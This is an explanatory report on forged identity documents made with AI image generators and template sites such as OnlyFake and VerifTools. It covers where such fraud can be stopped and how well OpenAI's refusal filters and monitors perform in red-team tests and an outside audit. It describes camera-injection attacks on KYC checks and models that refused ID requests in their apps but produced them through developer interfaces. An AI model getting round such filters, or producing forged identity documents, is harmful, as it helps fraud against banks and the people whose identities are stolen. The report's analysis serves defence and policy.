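# Forged Documents: Should the Defence Sit with the AI Image Generator or the Document Verifier?

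## How a forged document is used and where it can be stopped

Document forgery is making or altering a document to deceive whoever relies on it. People forge passports, identity cards, payslips, bills and receipts because these documents let a stranger trust a claim without knowing the person who makes it. A forger once had to produce a physical document that was convincing when handled. Many banks, employers and landlords now ask only for a photo of the document, which an AI image generator can produce. Here, "generator" means both the AI model that makes or edits images on request and the service around it.

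The company that runs the image generator can block requests for images of passports and similar documents, or the people who receive documents can stop relying on pictures and check something that no picture contains, such as a chip or an entry in a government register.

The argument over whether the defence should sit with the image generator or the document verifier reached a wide public in April 2025. Borys Musielak, a Polish engineer and investor, posted on X a passport he had made with ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In the post, reproduced in Paganini's *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport* (2025), he wrote that copying his own passport had taken five minutes and that most automated KYC systems "would likely accept" the result. KYC, or "know your customer", is the identity check that financial firms must make on new customers. Musielak added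 that any check "relying on images as 'proof' is now officially obsolete", and Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards* quoted him saying the same of selfies. Copycats posted fake Indian identity and tax cards across social media. ChatGPT soon began to refuse such requests, and some of the images it still produced carried words like "sample" or "not for official use".

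The Times of India then exaggerated the story, reporting that the passport had passed the checks at Revolut, a financial app, and Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Finanser's *I can create a fake Chris in minutes thanks to AI* (2025) repeated the claim, and Paganini also described the passport as "bypassing KYC" in a headline. Musielak told L33tz, in *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs*, that the newspaper "made it up". He had never tried the passport on any KYC system and was sure that a proper one would reject it. He also invests in Authlogic, an electronic identity product, so he had a stake in the remedy he recommended, the digital identity wallets that EU law requires. The episode is good evidence that a plausible picture of a passport is now easy to make, but it provides no evidence about whether a bank would accept one.

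### One bank account, three frauds

Suppose someone opens a bank account on a phone. The bank asks for a photo of an identity card and then a selfie, and its software compares the two faces. The bank is the verifier, the party that must decide whether to accept a document. The government office that gave out the card is the issuer.

A fraudster might send an entirely invented document. The Council of the EU's *PRADO FAQ*, a short guide for people who examine travel and identity papers, lists this as counterfeiting, "the complete reproduction of a document". Or the fraudster might alter a genuine card by changing the birth date or swapping the portrait. The third kind of fraud is impersonation, in which the wrong person presents a genuine document. The Council tells examiners to look for impersonation first, by comparing the photograph with the holder.

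AI image generators have changed who can attempt the first two. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on identity document fraud, sorts forgeries by the skill they require. It rates the barrier to generating a whole card as low to moderate, lower than the barrier to altering parts of a real card with specialised AI tools, because the forger only has to describe what they want.

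A similar case reached a court in Amsterdam in 2026. ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, asks applicants for photo ID and a selfie. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that a man used doctored images of his own face to open accounts there in other people's names. He got some of the identity documents from social media and others from people who answered an advert for a flat and were asked to send a copy. The scheme was discovered when one application paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) reported in June that he was sentenced to two and a half years in prison for opening 47 accounts. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026) reports that the bank's verification system had accepted the manipulated photos as correct.

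It is unclear which kind of fraud this was. The Dutch News account seems to describe impersonation, using other people's genuine documents and false selfies. iProov (2026), a company that sells face checks, says the technique merged the fraudster's face into the stolen ID photo, which would make the documents altered ones. The man was also charged with forging documents, which supports iProov's version but does not settle it. The difference matters because a tool that detects altered portraits cannot catch a fraud that uses an unaltered one. iProov also describes a Hong Kong case in which a group merged their own faces into the photos on 21 stolen identity cards and made 44 account applications, about 30 of which succeeded.

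### Five places to stop it

The first chance to stop a forged document comes when the forger makes the image. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider sees each request and can refuse it, as happened with ChatGPT after Musielak's post. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see or refuse requests. Forgers can also work without AI. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) examined samples from VerifTools, an underground supplier of false identity images, and found traces of standard image-editing software in their metadata.

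The forger then has to get the picture to the bank, either by holding a printed or on-screen fake up to the phone's camera (a presentation attack) or by feeding a file into the checking software in place of the camera's picture (an injection attack). Detectors look for the interference patterns that a photographed screen tends to leave and the printing dots that a photographed print leaves. An injected image may have neither, so Das and colleagues warn that detectors built around such traces can fail against it. A bank can make injection harder by refusing uploaded files and taking pictures only through its own app, provided that the app can tell a real camera from a software imitation. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes fraudsters who use these virtual cameras to play prepared video into the check. It also cites a 165% rise in deepfake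 detections over a year, reported by the identity firm Entrust. Because this figure counts only detected fakes, better detection would raise it just as more fraud would.

Next the bank checks the document itself. Staff or software look for mismatched fonts, broken background patterns, or fields that contradict one another. Das and colleagues tested publicly available AI models on synthetic identity cards that the models had not seen before. Even the strongest, under strict settings, passed more than a quarter of the fakes as genuine. Software can, however, confirm that nobody has changed data the issuer has digitally signed, and India prints a signed code on its identity card for this purpose. Inspecting the document will not catch someone using another person's genuine card.

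To check that the applicant is the person pictured on the card, the bank compares their selfie with the card's portrait. It may also run a liveness check, which tests whether the face before the camera belongs to a live person who is present. But a match doesn't show that the card is genuine, because a forger who puts their own face on an invented card will also match.

Finally, the bank can consult the issuer's records. The Council of the EU advises examiners to check the document number where possible, and a made-up number should fail. This check would not by itself catch Musielak's replica, because a faithful copy of a valid passport carries a valid number. The documents from the Amsterdam flat advert pose the same problem, because their owners had sent off copies, presumably still had the originals, and had no reason to report anything missing. A look-up exposes frauds like these only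 if the record includes the holder's portrait and the bank compares it with a live face.

| Point of defence | Invented document | Altered genuine document | Genuine document, wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | Refusal works on hosted models only | Refusal works on hosted models only | Helps only if the fraudster needs a doctored selfie |
| Sending the image | Can catch an injected picture | Can catch an injected picture | Can catch an injected selfie |
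| Checking the document | Unreliable from a photo, strong with signed data | Unreliable from a photo, strong with signed data | No help |
| Checking the person | No help if the forger's own face is on the card | No help if the forger has swapped the portrait | The main defence |
| Consulting the issuer's records | Works unless the forger copied a real person's details | Works if the record holds the changed detail | Works if the owner reported a loss, or the record holds a portrait |

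Checking the document and checking the person have opposite weaknesses, so a bank that does only one of them well is still vulnerable to fraud. The ABN AMRO fraudster only had to get past the face comparison.

### Why a picture is weaker than the card

The bank in the example never handles the card, so it misses most of the evidence that a physical examination would provide. The Council of the EU summarises its advice on examining documents as "feel, look, tilt". An examiner runs a finger over raised ink or engraving, holds the page to the light to find a watermark, and tilts the document to see the hologram and colour-shifting inks change. A bank with only a still photo can't feel or tilt the card. It can still make some visual checks, but some inks show only under ultraviolet light, and microprint needs a magnifying glass.

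How much evidence of forgery remains depends on how the verifier captures the document. Das and colleagues note that a flatbed scanner preserves microprint and fine security patterns. A phone photo adds blur, uneven light and compression. Video recovers some evidence from movement and depth. The chip in a modern passport provides the strongest evidence because it can authenticate itself cryptographically, which a visual forgery cannot imitate. However, the verifier needs a reader, and many remote procedures have no way to use one.

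Image generators are worst at reproducing the same details that a photo loses. Vinogradov tested a range of open and commercial models on generic and privately owned cards, having them generate documents from scratch, replace portraits and add text. The layout and colours were plausible, but the material detail was not. Security patterns came out smooth, microtext was unreadable, and portraits that should have looked laser-engraved looked like grey digital photos. Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the danger, at least where the verifier examines texture. This conclusion rests on one examiner's judgement of illustrative samples from unmodified models, with no count of how many would pass. There is also a large exception, which Vinogradov acknowledges. Blurred or heavily compressed photos lose the telling detail whether the document is genuine or false, so neither a person nor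 a program can say much about it.

That largely reconciles Vinogradov with Musielak's post. A generated card can be a poor forgery of the physical document but a good forgery of the snapshot that a careless verifier accepts. Vinogradov cites advice from Singapore's financial regulator that banks should address this weakness by asking for a short video of the customer tilting the document, requiring a minimum resolution, and comparing what the document shows with trusted data from elsewhere.

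### Stop the forgery, or stop trusting the picture?

A defence's effect depends on its coverage, meaning the share of forgery attempts that encounter it, and on displacement, meaning blocked forgers switching to another tool or a less careful verifier. As a hypothetical example, if 40 of every 100 forgers use hosted models and refusals block 90% of those 40, refusals stop 36 forgeries. If half of the blocked forgers then download an open-weight model and continue, refusals prevent only 18.

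A bank can check every application it receives, whatever tool made the image, but a fraudster it turns away can try another bank. There is some sign of this in research by the identity firm Socure, summarised in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026), which found that offenders are targeting more businesses and exploiting genuine identities to evade traditional checks. However, Socure sells identity checks, and offenders could be targeting more businesses because the tools are easier to use as well as because banks turn them away.

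Stopping forgeries at the image generator means that one change by one provider protects everyone downstream, including landlords without chip readers. It probably also deters casual forgers, who would spend five minutes on a fake payslip but not a weekend learning to run a model at home. But refusals can also block harmless requests, such as a prop for a film, and they don't stop anyone from using open-weight models or ordinary editing software.

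Refusing to accept pictures as proof would defeat a forgery however it was made. It would also remove much of the reason for people to send copies of their identity cards to strangers, which is how the Amsterdam fraudster got some of his supply. But it would burden verifiers and honest customers. L33tz objects that digital identity schemes collect far more about a person than a plastic card shows, and that fraudsters can obtain digital identities too. The systems at ID.me, a US identity provider, missed bogus accounts backed by fake driving licences that showed the suspect in a curly wig. Issuers can guard against this by meeting applicants face to face, but that takes time. James Jackson, a journalist in Germany, needed three appointments at a citizens' office to get his electronic identity, one of them to set the password.

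## OnlyFake: selling forged identity documents

OnlyFake was an underground website that sold pictures of false passports, driving licences and identity cards. It became famous as an AI forger in February 2024, more than a year before Musielak posted his ChatGPT passport. Its Ukrainian owner, Yurii Nazarenko, has since pleaded guilty in New York and given a long interview, so readers can now check the site's advertising against his account and the court record.

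### From a week's work to an order form

Nazarenko told his story to the reporter who had first exposed the site. According to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), he started in his grandfather's flat, editing passport scans in Photoshop. One good forgery could take him a week. He then made templates, which were faster but still slow because he filled them in himself. Next he built a website that put each customer's details into the template automatically. He added generative AI last, once it had become mainstream.

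He needed genuine documents to copy. He offered money on Telegram for high-quality scans of identity documents, mainly American ones, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the interview.

The seller's old forum posts fit this order of events. Indra (2025), in *Chasing OnlyFake*, traced them back to 2020 for Resistant AI, a company that sells forgery detection. An archived copy of the seller's website from August 2021 shows passport, licence, utility bill and payment card templates for sale, and Indra found nothing in it that clearly used AI. The OnlyFake name appeared in 2022. In 2023 the seller launched a version that could produce documents in batches from a spreadsheet, and announced that the era of forging in Photoshop was ending.

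### What the court record confirms

Nazarenko pleaded guilty on 26 February 2026 to one count of conspiracy. According to *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the site offered driving licences for all fifty US states, US passports, Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers could make the result look like a scan or a photo of a card lying on a table. Customers generated at least about 10,000 fakes between 2021 and 2024, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds.

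Prosecutors gave no price. The usual figure of $15 comes from the seller's advertisements and from the first report on the site, 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. That price is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because dividing the $1.2 million forfeiture by 10,000 documents gives $120 each. Either OnlyFake sold far more than 10,000 documents (80,000 at full price, and more with bulk discounts), or much of the money came from something else, such as the older template business. The first explanation is possible because prosecutors said "at least" 10,000. They also put customers' payments at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which is inconsistent with the forfeiture unless that figure is also a minimum.

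Nazarenko faced up to 15 years in prison, but in June 2026 the judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, as Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reported. Prosecutors dropped the other six counts and the court ordered his removal to Ukraine, according to court papers seen by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию*, 2026). He spent about two more months in immigration detention before he left.

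According to Antipov, Nazarenko sold the means of defeating KYC checks but cashed out his cryptocurrency through an exchange account in his own name, which left the kind of record those checks are meant to create.

### What the fakes got past

The best evidence comes from 404 Media, which used an OnlyFake document to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. PetaPixel's *'OnlyFake' is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* (2024) notes that the document was a British passport. Jumio, an identity-checking company, reportedly supplied part of OKX's system. Biometric Update's *A big-box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some* reports that Jumio's chief technology officer pointed to OKX's infrastructure as the cause. OKX said it was investigating. Former employees later said that the exchange had tightened its checks after the test, according to Antipov.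 If so, the journalist's $15 purchase did more to close that gap than any action against the seller.

Indra compiled a list of more than 50 companies, most of them in cryptocurrency, whose checks OnlyFake documents had allegedly passed. The list is based on screenshots that customers sent to the seller, who reposted them as advertising. One success is enough to show that a fake could get through, but the seller had no reason to post failures, so the list is weak evidence of how many fakes the same companies rejected.

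Some customers wanted the documents for more than opening bank and exchange accounts. In February 2024 a United Nations panel of experts wrote to OnlyFake that North Korean IT workers had used its passports and licences to register on freelance job sites, social networks and payment services, and so find work under false names. Antipov reports that Nazarenko refused to give the panel the information it requested. An employer or a freelance platform may examine a document much less closely than a bank does.

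404 Media reported that OnlyFake went offline after the outlet's investigation, but Indra found the site working again by 13 April 2024. The relaunched site carried new disclaimers, including one quoted by Biometric Update that limited the pictures to films, television and web illustrations, and gave "online account verification" as an example of a web illustration.

FBI agents bought five documents from the site that May and June and received all five as advertised. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, which draws on the indictment, reports that a customer service worker also advised an agent on getting the fakes past crypto exchanges. The website was still online shortly after Nazarenko's plea, though perhaps no one was left to fill orders.

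### VerifTools, the rival that came back

VerifTools ran a similar and, by the available figures, bigger business. In August 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico announced in *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* that the government had seized two VerifTools marketplace web addresses and a blog. The FBI, which had been investigating since 2022, had bought fake New Mexico driving licences from the site and traced about $6.4 million in proceeds to it. SecurityWeek reported that Dutch police took two physical and 21 virtual servers from a data centre in Amsterdam. Prosecutors named no defendant.

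The operators announced a new address the day the seizure became public. Indra (2025), in *How the FBI took down a template farm (except it didn’t)*, counted about 80,000 unique visitors a month at the replacement sites by that December. His company sells detection tools, so it benefits from the message that sellers of fakes are "unkillable", but Cyber Daily's *US and Dutch authorities seize fake ID marketplace VerifTools* (2025) also reported that the marketplace seemed to resurface soon afterwards.

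How much damage the seizure appears to have done depends on the baseline. VerifTools' original address drew 285,000 monthly visitors at its peak in February 2024, and 80,000 is a large drop from that. But the same address was down to about 10,000 by June 2025, before the seizure, possibly because the operators were moving customers to back-up sites. Measured from there, the seizure did little visible damage. The peak came in the month when OnlyFake went dark, so OnlyFake's customers may have switched to VerifTools, but it might equally reflect the publicity or growth that had been under way for a year.

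### How much of this needed an AI generator?

There is strong evidence that OnlyFake mostly ran on templates, although it advertised "neural networks" and the press repeated the phrase. The business was selling documents in 2021, before image generators became popular. 404 Media tested the service in 2024 and saw no sign that it used generative AI tools.

Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud* describes each fake as a stack of prepared layers, with the text, portrait and signature placed over a fixed copy of the card. The site's help page supports this. The sellers wrote there that customers could not download the finished Photoshop file because then "you can steal all of our templates", which suggests that the business relied on its templates rather than on a neural network. Prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced the plea.

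Nazarenko, however, said that he did incorporate generative AI. According to Antipov's summary, the team used it to make faces and backgrounds. Indra also concluded that AI probably produced portraits and signatures, but called the rest of the AI talk a marketing hook. These accounts are broadly consistent with a template supplying the document and AI supplying some of what went on or around it. They differ over backgrounds, which Resistant AI counted among the templates, and nobody outside the business seems to have seen the software. Still, Nazarenko's claim is modest, and he no longer has a product to promote.

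VerifTools is the better test of whether the trade depended on image generators, because it apparently did not use AI. Vinogradov could offer only a hypothesis about OnlyFake, but found that VerifTools combined fixed templates with a small set of backgrounds. VerifTools' $6.4 million is more than five times what Nazarenko forfeited. The two sums come from separate investigations and may not measure the same thing, but they make it hard to argue that the trade depended on image generators. Entrust's *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025) makes the same point about the years before either site was famous, when forgers already combined online templates with Photoshop. Entrust sells identity checks, so it would have more to gain from calling the threat new.

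AI probably did matter for selling in bulk. A forger who orders a thousand licences needs a thousand faces, and a verifier that receives many of them can look for repeats. Resistant AI recommends comparing each new document with earlier ones for the same background, lighting or camera angle. This check can catch a seller who reuses a handful of stock backgrounds. It is less effective against one who can generate a new face and tabletop for every order, although the template underneath still repeats. It also requires many documents to compare, so it suits a crypto exchange with thousands of applications better than a landlord who may see only one.

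### What a false identity costs

OnlyFake charged $15 for one document and $1,500 for a thousand, with several price tiers in between. VerifTools sold documents from $9. A template that the buyer must edit does not necessarily cost less. Resistant AI (2022) counted more than 150 sites offering over 200,000 templates, and the average prices it reported were higher than VerifTools' lowest price for a finished fake.

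| What the buyer gets | Price | Date of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished identity document from OnlyFake | $15 | 2025 | Indra |
| Each document in an OnlyFake order of ten | $9.90 | 2025 | Indra |
| Each document in an OnlyFake order of 1,000 | $1.50 | 2025 | Indra |
| One finished identity document from VerifTools | From $9 | 2025 | U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico |
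| Utility bill template, average | $17 | 2022 | Resistant AI |
| Bank document template, average | $18 | 2022 | Resistant AI |
| Business licence template, average | $34 | 2022 | Resistant AI |

A template can be reused, which may explain the higher price. In June 2026, Resistant AI (2026) described hundreds of sites still trading, including the first it had seen that charged by subscription instead of per document.

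For any of these prices, the customer gets only a picture, and may still need a real person's details and a matching selfie to complete a false identity. Nazarenko told 404 Media in 2024 that he planned to add a selfie generator. A verifier can make fraud more expensive through these extra requirements, since the document itself costs only about as much as a takeaway lunch.

### What a refusal would have prevented

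Refusals by AI image generators would have prevented almost none of OnlyFake's sales between 2021 and 2024, because customers ordered through a form on its site and didn't need a chatbot. Chatbots couldn't have replaced the site at the time either. Resistant AI explained in 2024 that generators still struggled to keep a whole card consistent or write legible text on it. If Nazarenko used a hosted model for faces and tabletops, he could have done so without mentioning a passport, so a filter for forged documents would have had nothing to detect.

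From 2025, ChatGPT could draw a plausible passport for anyone who asked, so refusing such requests closed off a route that was quicker than OnlyFake and almost free. A forger who was refused could still use a site like VerifTools, but would have to find it, pay in cryptocurrency and trust a criminal to deliver. Those obstacles may deter casual forgers, but they matter much less to the bulk buyers OnlyFake's discounts were designed to attract. Someone ordering a thousand licences at $1.50 each already has a supplier and gains little from persuading a chatbot.

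### Whether US law reaches the tool

Nazarenko's conviction rests on section 1028 of title 18 of the US Code, the federal law on false identification documents. The section makes it a crime to knowingly produce a false identification document without lawful authority, or to pass one on knowing its origin. The definition covers documents of a type commonly accepted as identification that appear to come from a US or foreign government but were not issued by one. It also covers genuine documents altered to deceive.

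Prosecutors do not have to show what the buyer did with the document, so OnlyFake's disclaimer that its products were for use "as a joke for friends", which Frank on Fraud quotes from the indictment, offered little protection. A fake electricity bill would normally fall outside the section because it does not appear to come from a government, though other fraud laws may apply.

Section 1028 also prohibits making, passing on or possessing a "document-making implement" with the intent that someone will use it to produce a false document. The definition includes templates, computer files, hardware and software if they are "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identification documents or other such tools. The relaunched OnlyFake assured visitors that owning one of its templates was legal and only making a physical card was illegal. The wording of Section 1028 does not support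 that assurance for anyone who intended to fill in the template.

The New York prosecutors called the case one of the first brought over digital fakes. Because Nazarenko pleaded guilty, no jury had to consider whether an image with no physical card counts as a "document".

A general-purpose image generator does not fit the definition of a document-making implement, because its developer configured it to draw almost anything and its users mostly ask for things other than forged documents. Even if a court disagreed, prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer intended it for forgery. Knowing that some users will misuse it does not amount to that intent.

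The answer changes for someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on passport scans and sells the result. That model is software "specifically configured" for making identification documents, and the seller's intent would not be hard to infer. A website that takes passport orders and fills them using someone else's generator would be in much the same position, as OnlyFake was.

The harder case is a provider that delivers a picture of a false passport even though its own filter flagged the request. Instead of relying on the wording on tools, prosecutors might argue that the company itself knowingly produced a false document. That argument would be novel, and the provider could answer that its user produced the document. Apart from that possible liability, section 1028 does not require AI companies to refuse passport requests, so those that do are enforcing their own rules.

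## Refusals in ChatGPT Images and other hosted image generators

OpenAI enforces its rules through a chain of automatic checks around its image generator, ChatGPT Images. It describes these checks, and reports some tests of them, in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The two most relevant here are the *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September.

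### Four checks on one request

When a user uploads a photo of a driving licence and asks ChatGPT to change the year of birth, other software checks the request against OpenAI's policies before it reaches the image model, and can refuse it. Images 2.0 used classifiers for this check, which are programs that sort requests into allowed and forbidden. By Images 2.5, OpenAI was using language models, which should cope better with unusual wording.

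If the request passes, a separate monitor checks everything that goes into the image model. The monitor is an AI model that handles text and pictures, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the company's policies. If it finds a violation in any input, no image is made. For Images 2.5, OpenAI also describes analysing the uploaded picture and written request together to detect malicious edits. This matters for altered documents because a photo of a licence and an instruction to replace one number with another are each innocent alone, and only the combination reveals the forgery. When GPT-4o's image generator launched, OpenAI (2025) listed working from an existing image among the new capabilities that created new risks.

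The monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This catches forgeries that were not evident from the request, such as a convincing passport that a vague prompt happened to produce.

The last safeguard is action against the user's account, and OpenAI has published less about it. It says it has expanded monitoring and enforcement during and after image generation. But in the cards, it describes account suspension only for biological misuse, where automated systems and human reviewers look for repeated attempts and OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts responsible. OpenAI does not state in either card whether someone who keeps requesting passport images would lose access.

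A user can try again after a refusal. If a set of filters missed 3% of attempts and each attempt were independent, a forger would have about an even chance of at least one success in 23 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since similar requests tend to get similar verdicts, but a provider that never closes accounts lets a forger keep trying indefinitely.

### What got through in OpenAI's tests

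To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. It generated 3,112 images from them, and an AI grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide whether each image broke policy. OpenAI then determined which of the forbidden images the request check and the image monitor would each have stopped. It repeated the test in "thinking mode", in which the model reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

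| Images 2.0 test | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images made from hostile prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image monitor | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

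In standard mode, the image monitor alone would have missed 87 forbidden images. The request check caught 60 of them, leaving 27. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 20 images would have passed both, so 27 is not much worse. The checks mostly fail on different images, which is a good reason to have both.

OpenAI instead emphasises that 99.1% of the images in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were either harmless or caught by the filters. Much of that success comes from the image model rather than the filters, because 2,427 of the 3,112 standard images did not break policy. The model accounts for an even larger share in thinking mode, since OpenAI trained it to turn a hostile request into a harmless picture. But when thinking mode did produce a forbidden image, the filters missed one in eight, compared with one in 25 in standard mode.

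For Images 2.5, OpenAI counted how many hostile prompts ended with the user seeing a forbidden image. The rate was 1.09% for one version of the model, Sunburst, and 1.41% for the other, Flare. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, nearly twice the 0.87% implied by the April results, so the April and September tests evidently differed and their figures are not comparable. None of the September differences in this rate was statistically significant.

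Of the nine categories, both new versions did worst in "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", where 2.86% of hostile prompts produced a forbidden image with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare. It was also the only category in which both did worse than Images 2.0, at 2.45%. OpenAI calls the increase insignificant, which seems fair. The percentages match seven images out of 245 for Sunburst, eight for Flare and six for Images 2.0, so the increase was probably one or two images.

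The comparison with other categories is more worrying. For sexual images, Sunburst's filters blocked 89.1% of prompts and let unsafe images through for 0.52%. For wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let unsafe images through for 2.86%. Both rates of unsafe images are low, but the filters blocked roughly 170 prompts for every unsafe sexual image they let through, compared with between three and four for wrongdoing. Most wrongdoing prompts (86.9%) ended in an image that the grader considered safe. Some of those images may have only looked harmless, since OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

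OpenAI gives no figure for forged documents in either card. They seem to fit best under wrongdoing, but the company does not list what it included in that category. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for that model too, so the September figures describe the previous version.

### The AI or Not audit

The best outside evidence on fake IDs is *AI Generates Fake IDs*, a June 2026 audit by AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated images. The company tried 75 times to get identity documents from 16 commercial image models, and 69 attempts (92%) produced an ID of some quality. The requests covered driving licences, passports and national identity cards from 17 countries and the 16 most populous US states.

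"Of some quality" covers a wide range. Eleven of the models produced documents with obvious faults, such as wrong fonts or garbled small print, and AI or Not expects these to fail a visual inspection. The other five produced at least some documents that it graded "plausible with no noticeable defects". These were ChatGPT with Images 2.0, Google's Gemini and Imagen 4 Ultra, Grok, and Recraft v4. Gemini had already produced fake versions of India's Aadhaar identity card. AI or Not did not publish how many of the 69 documents met the higher standard, so the 92% is not the chance of getting a usable forgery.

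The requests were also skewed toward success, because AI or Not based them on prompts that X users had been sharing since late April, often alongside the fake documents they had obtained. Requests that have already worked for someone will succeed more often than a beginner's first attempt. But a forger can copy a popular post as easily as an auditor can, so the audit may be a reasonable guide to what a forger who follows social media can get.

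In the audit, ChatGPT and Recraft refused some requests in their consumer apps but fulfilled them through the developer interface, which lets other companies' software call the model directly. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* adds that both apps declined to make identity documents for children, citing safety, while the developer interface produced them. No model refused every request in both the app and the developer interface.

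Only six of the 75 attempts ended without an ID, so this comparison probably rests on a few refusals. The testers also reached the developer interface through another company's platform, whose settings may explain part of the difference. If the gap is real, it mainly helps forgery businesses, because a business like OnlyFake would connect its order form to the developer interface, while someone who wants one fake licence is likely to open the app.

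OpenAI reports that 99% of hostile prompts ended safely, while the auditor AI or Not got IDs 92% of the time. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's is an average over every kind of forbidden image and AI or Not's is an average over 16 models, with no separate rate for ChatGPT. The two may also define failure differently. AI or Not counted any recognisable ID, whereas OpenAI's grader counted only images that broke its policy, and the company does not explain in the cards whether a licence for an invented person does so.

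AI or Not also uses the audit to promote its own detector, which it reports flagged every fake, and recommends that banks add AI detection to their checks. It gave no figure for how often the detector wrongly flags photos of genuine documents, which a bank would need before buying. The auditors also did not test the fakes against a chip reader, an issuer's database, a liveness check, or the check digits in the machine-readable lines of a passport. AI or Not accepts that a generated picture alone does not defeat all of these.

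The high grades are also hard to reconcile with the flaws that Vinogradov found in generated documents. AI or Not's graders may have been less strict than a document examiner, or newer models may have improved. In either case, the graders assessed the generated files, not physical cards.

### The same picture for a film or a fraud

OpenAI's filters can judge most sexual or violent images by what the picture shows. A forged passport is harder to judge because the picture alone does not show what it is for. A film production may want one for a close-up, a bank to train its staff, a researcher to test a fraud detector, and a fraudster to open an account. All four could ask for the same image and receive identical files.

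Asking users about their purpose does not help much, because a fraudster can claim to be making a film, much as OnlyFake's disclaimer did.

A provider can instead set rules about features that the filters can detect, but each rule also interferes with legitimate uses. It could refuse to reproduce real governments' designs, but a film set in California needs a Californian licence. It could refuse to edit photos of genuine documents, which would stop many alterations but also stop a tenant from blanking out a document number before sending a copy to a landlord. In April 2025, ChatGPT added words like "sample" to some images, which works for a classroom handout but ruins a film prop. Refusing to put a real person's details on a document seems to block fewer legitimate uses, but the software would have to determine whether the person exists.

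Even small error rates matter at the volume of images being generated. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Suppose, hypothetically, that one image in 1,000 resembles an official document, and that one in 100 of those is for fraud. That would be 4 million document images a week, 40,000 of them fraudulent. A filter that judged both kinds correctly 95% of the time would stop 38,000 frauds but also refuse 198,000 honest requests, about five for every fraud it stopped. A blanket refusal would stop all 40,000 frauds but also refuse almost 4 million honest requests. The true proportions are unknown, and they largely determine whether strict refusal is worthwhile.

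OpenAI says it prefers to allow more. Its GPT-4o system card, quoted in *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* on the German technology news site The Decoder, states the company's aim to "maximize helpfulness and creative freedom for our users while minimizing harm." The Decoder gave examples of what that freedom allowed, including fake bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions.

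The Decoder replies that volume alone can overwhelm the people who check documents. Many check only briefly, for instance when handling small compensation claims, rental payment histories or the first round of job applications. If an insurer still catches 90% of fakes, ten get through when it receives 100, and 100 get through when it receives 1,000. This argument applies mainly to casual forgers, since organised fraudsters already had suppliers.

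AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told Biometric Update that the generators' protections are "either missing or sitting in the wrong place". If a company refuses to make a fake ID in its app but makes the same one for developers, creative freedom does not explain the difference. OpenAI could answer that developers have more legitimate reasons to want such images, such as testing identity-checking software, but that would justify giving access only to developers it had vetted.

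### Wrongly refused requests

OpenAI's system cards do not show how often it refuses honest requests. The company tested its filters on hostile prompts, which cannot measure how many honest requests the filters block. For its biological-risk monitor, it measured precision, the share of blocked items that deserved blocking, but reported only that the rate was comparable to that of its text filters. It published no precision results for forged documents.

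The available evidence is anecdotal. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the API rejected an image of two television aerobics presenters as sexual, although ChatGPT generated it from the same prompt. The user had requested six images and got only an error message. Another user reports refusals for a picture of a woman getting ready for a party. Others in the thread did not have this problem, and people whose requests succeed rarely start threads about it.

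AI or Not's audit found the developer interface more permissive about identity documents, while the users who complained found it stricter about photographs of women. Both findings could be true if OpenAI tunes its filters separately for each product and each kind of harm. A forger's or designer's experience of one product is therefore a poor guide to the other.

Refusing to generate a document probably does little harm to honest users in most cases, since a film's art department, for example, can draw its own passport. It does more harm to a company that builds a product on the developer interface, because one unpredictable refusal can break a customer's order. A refused forger loses only a few minutes if another generator accepts the request. The effect of a refusal on both honest users and forgers therefore depends on what other providers do.

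### Marking the images that get through

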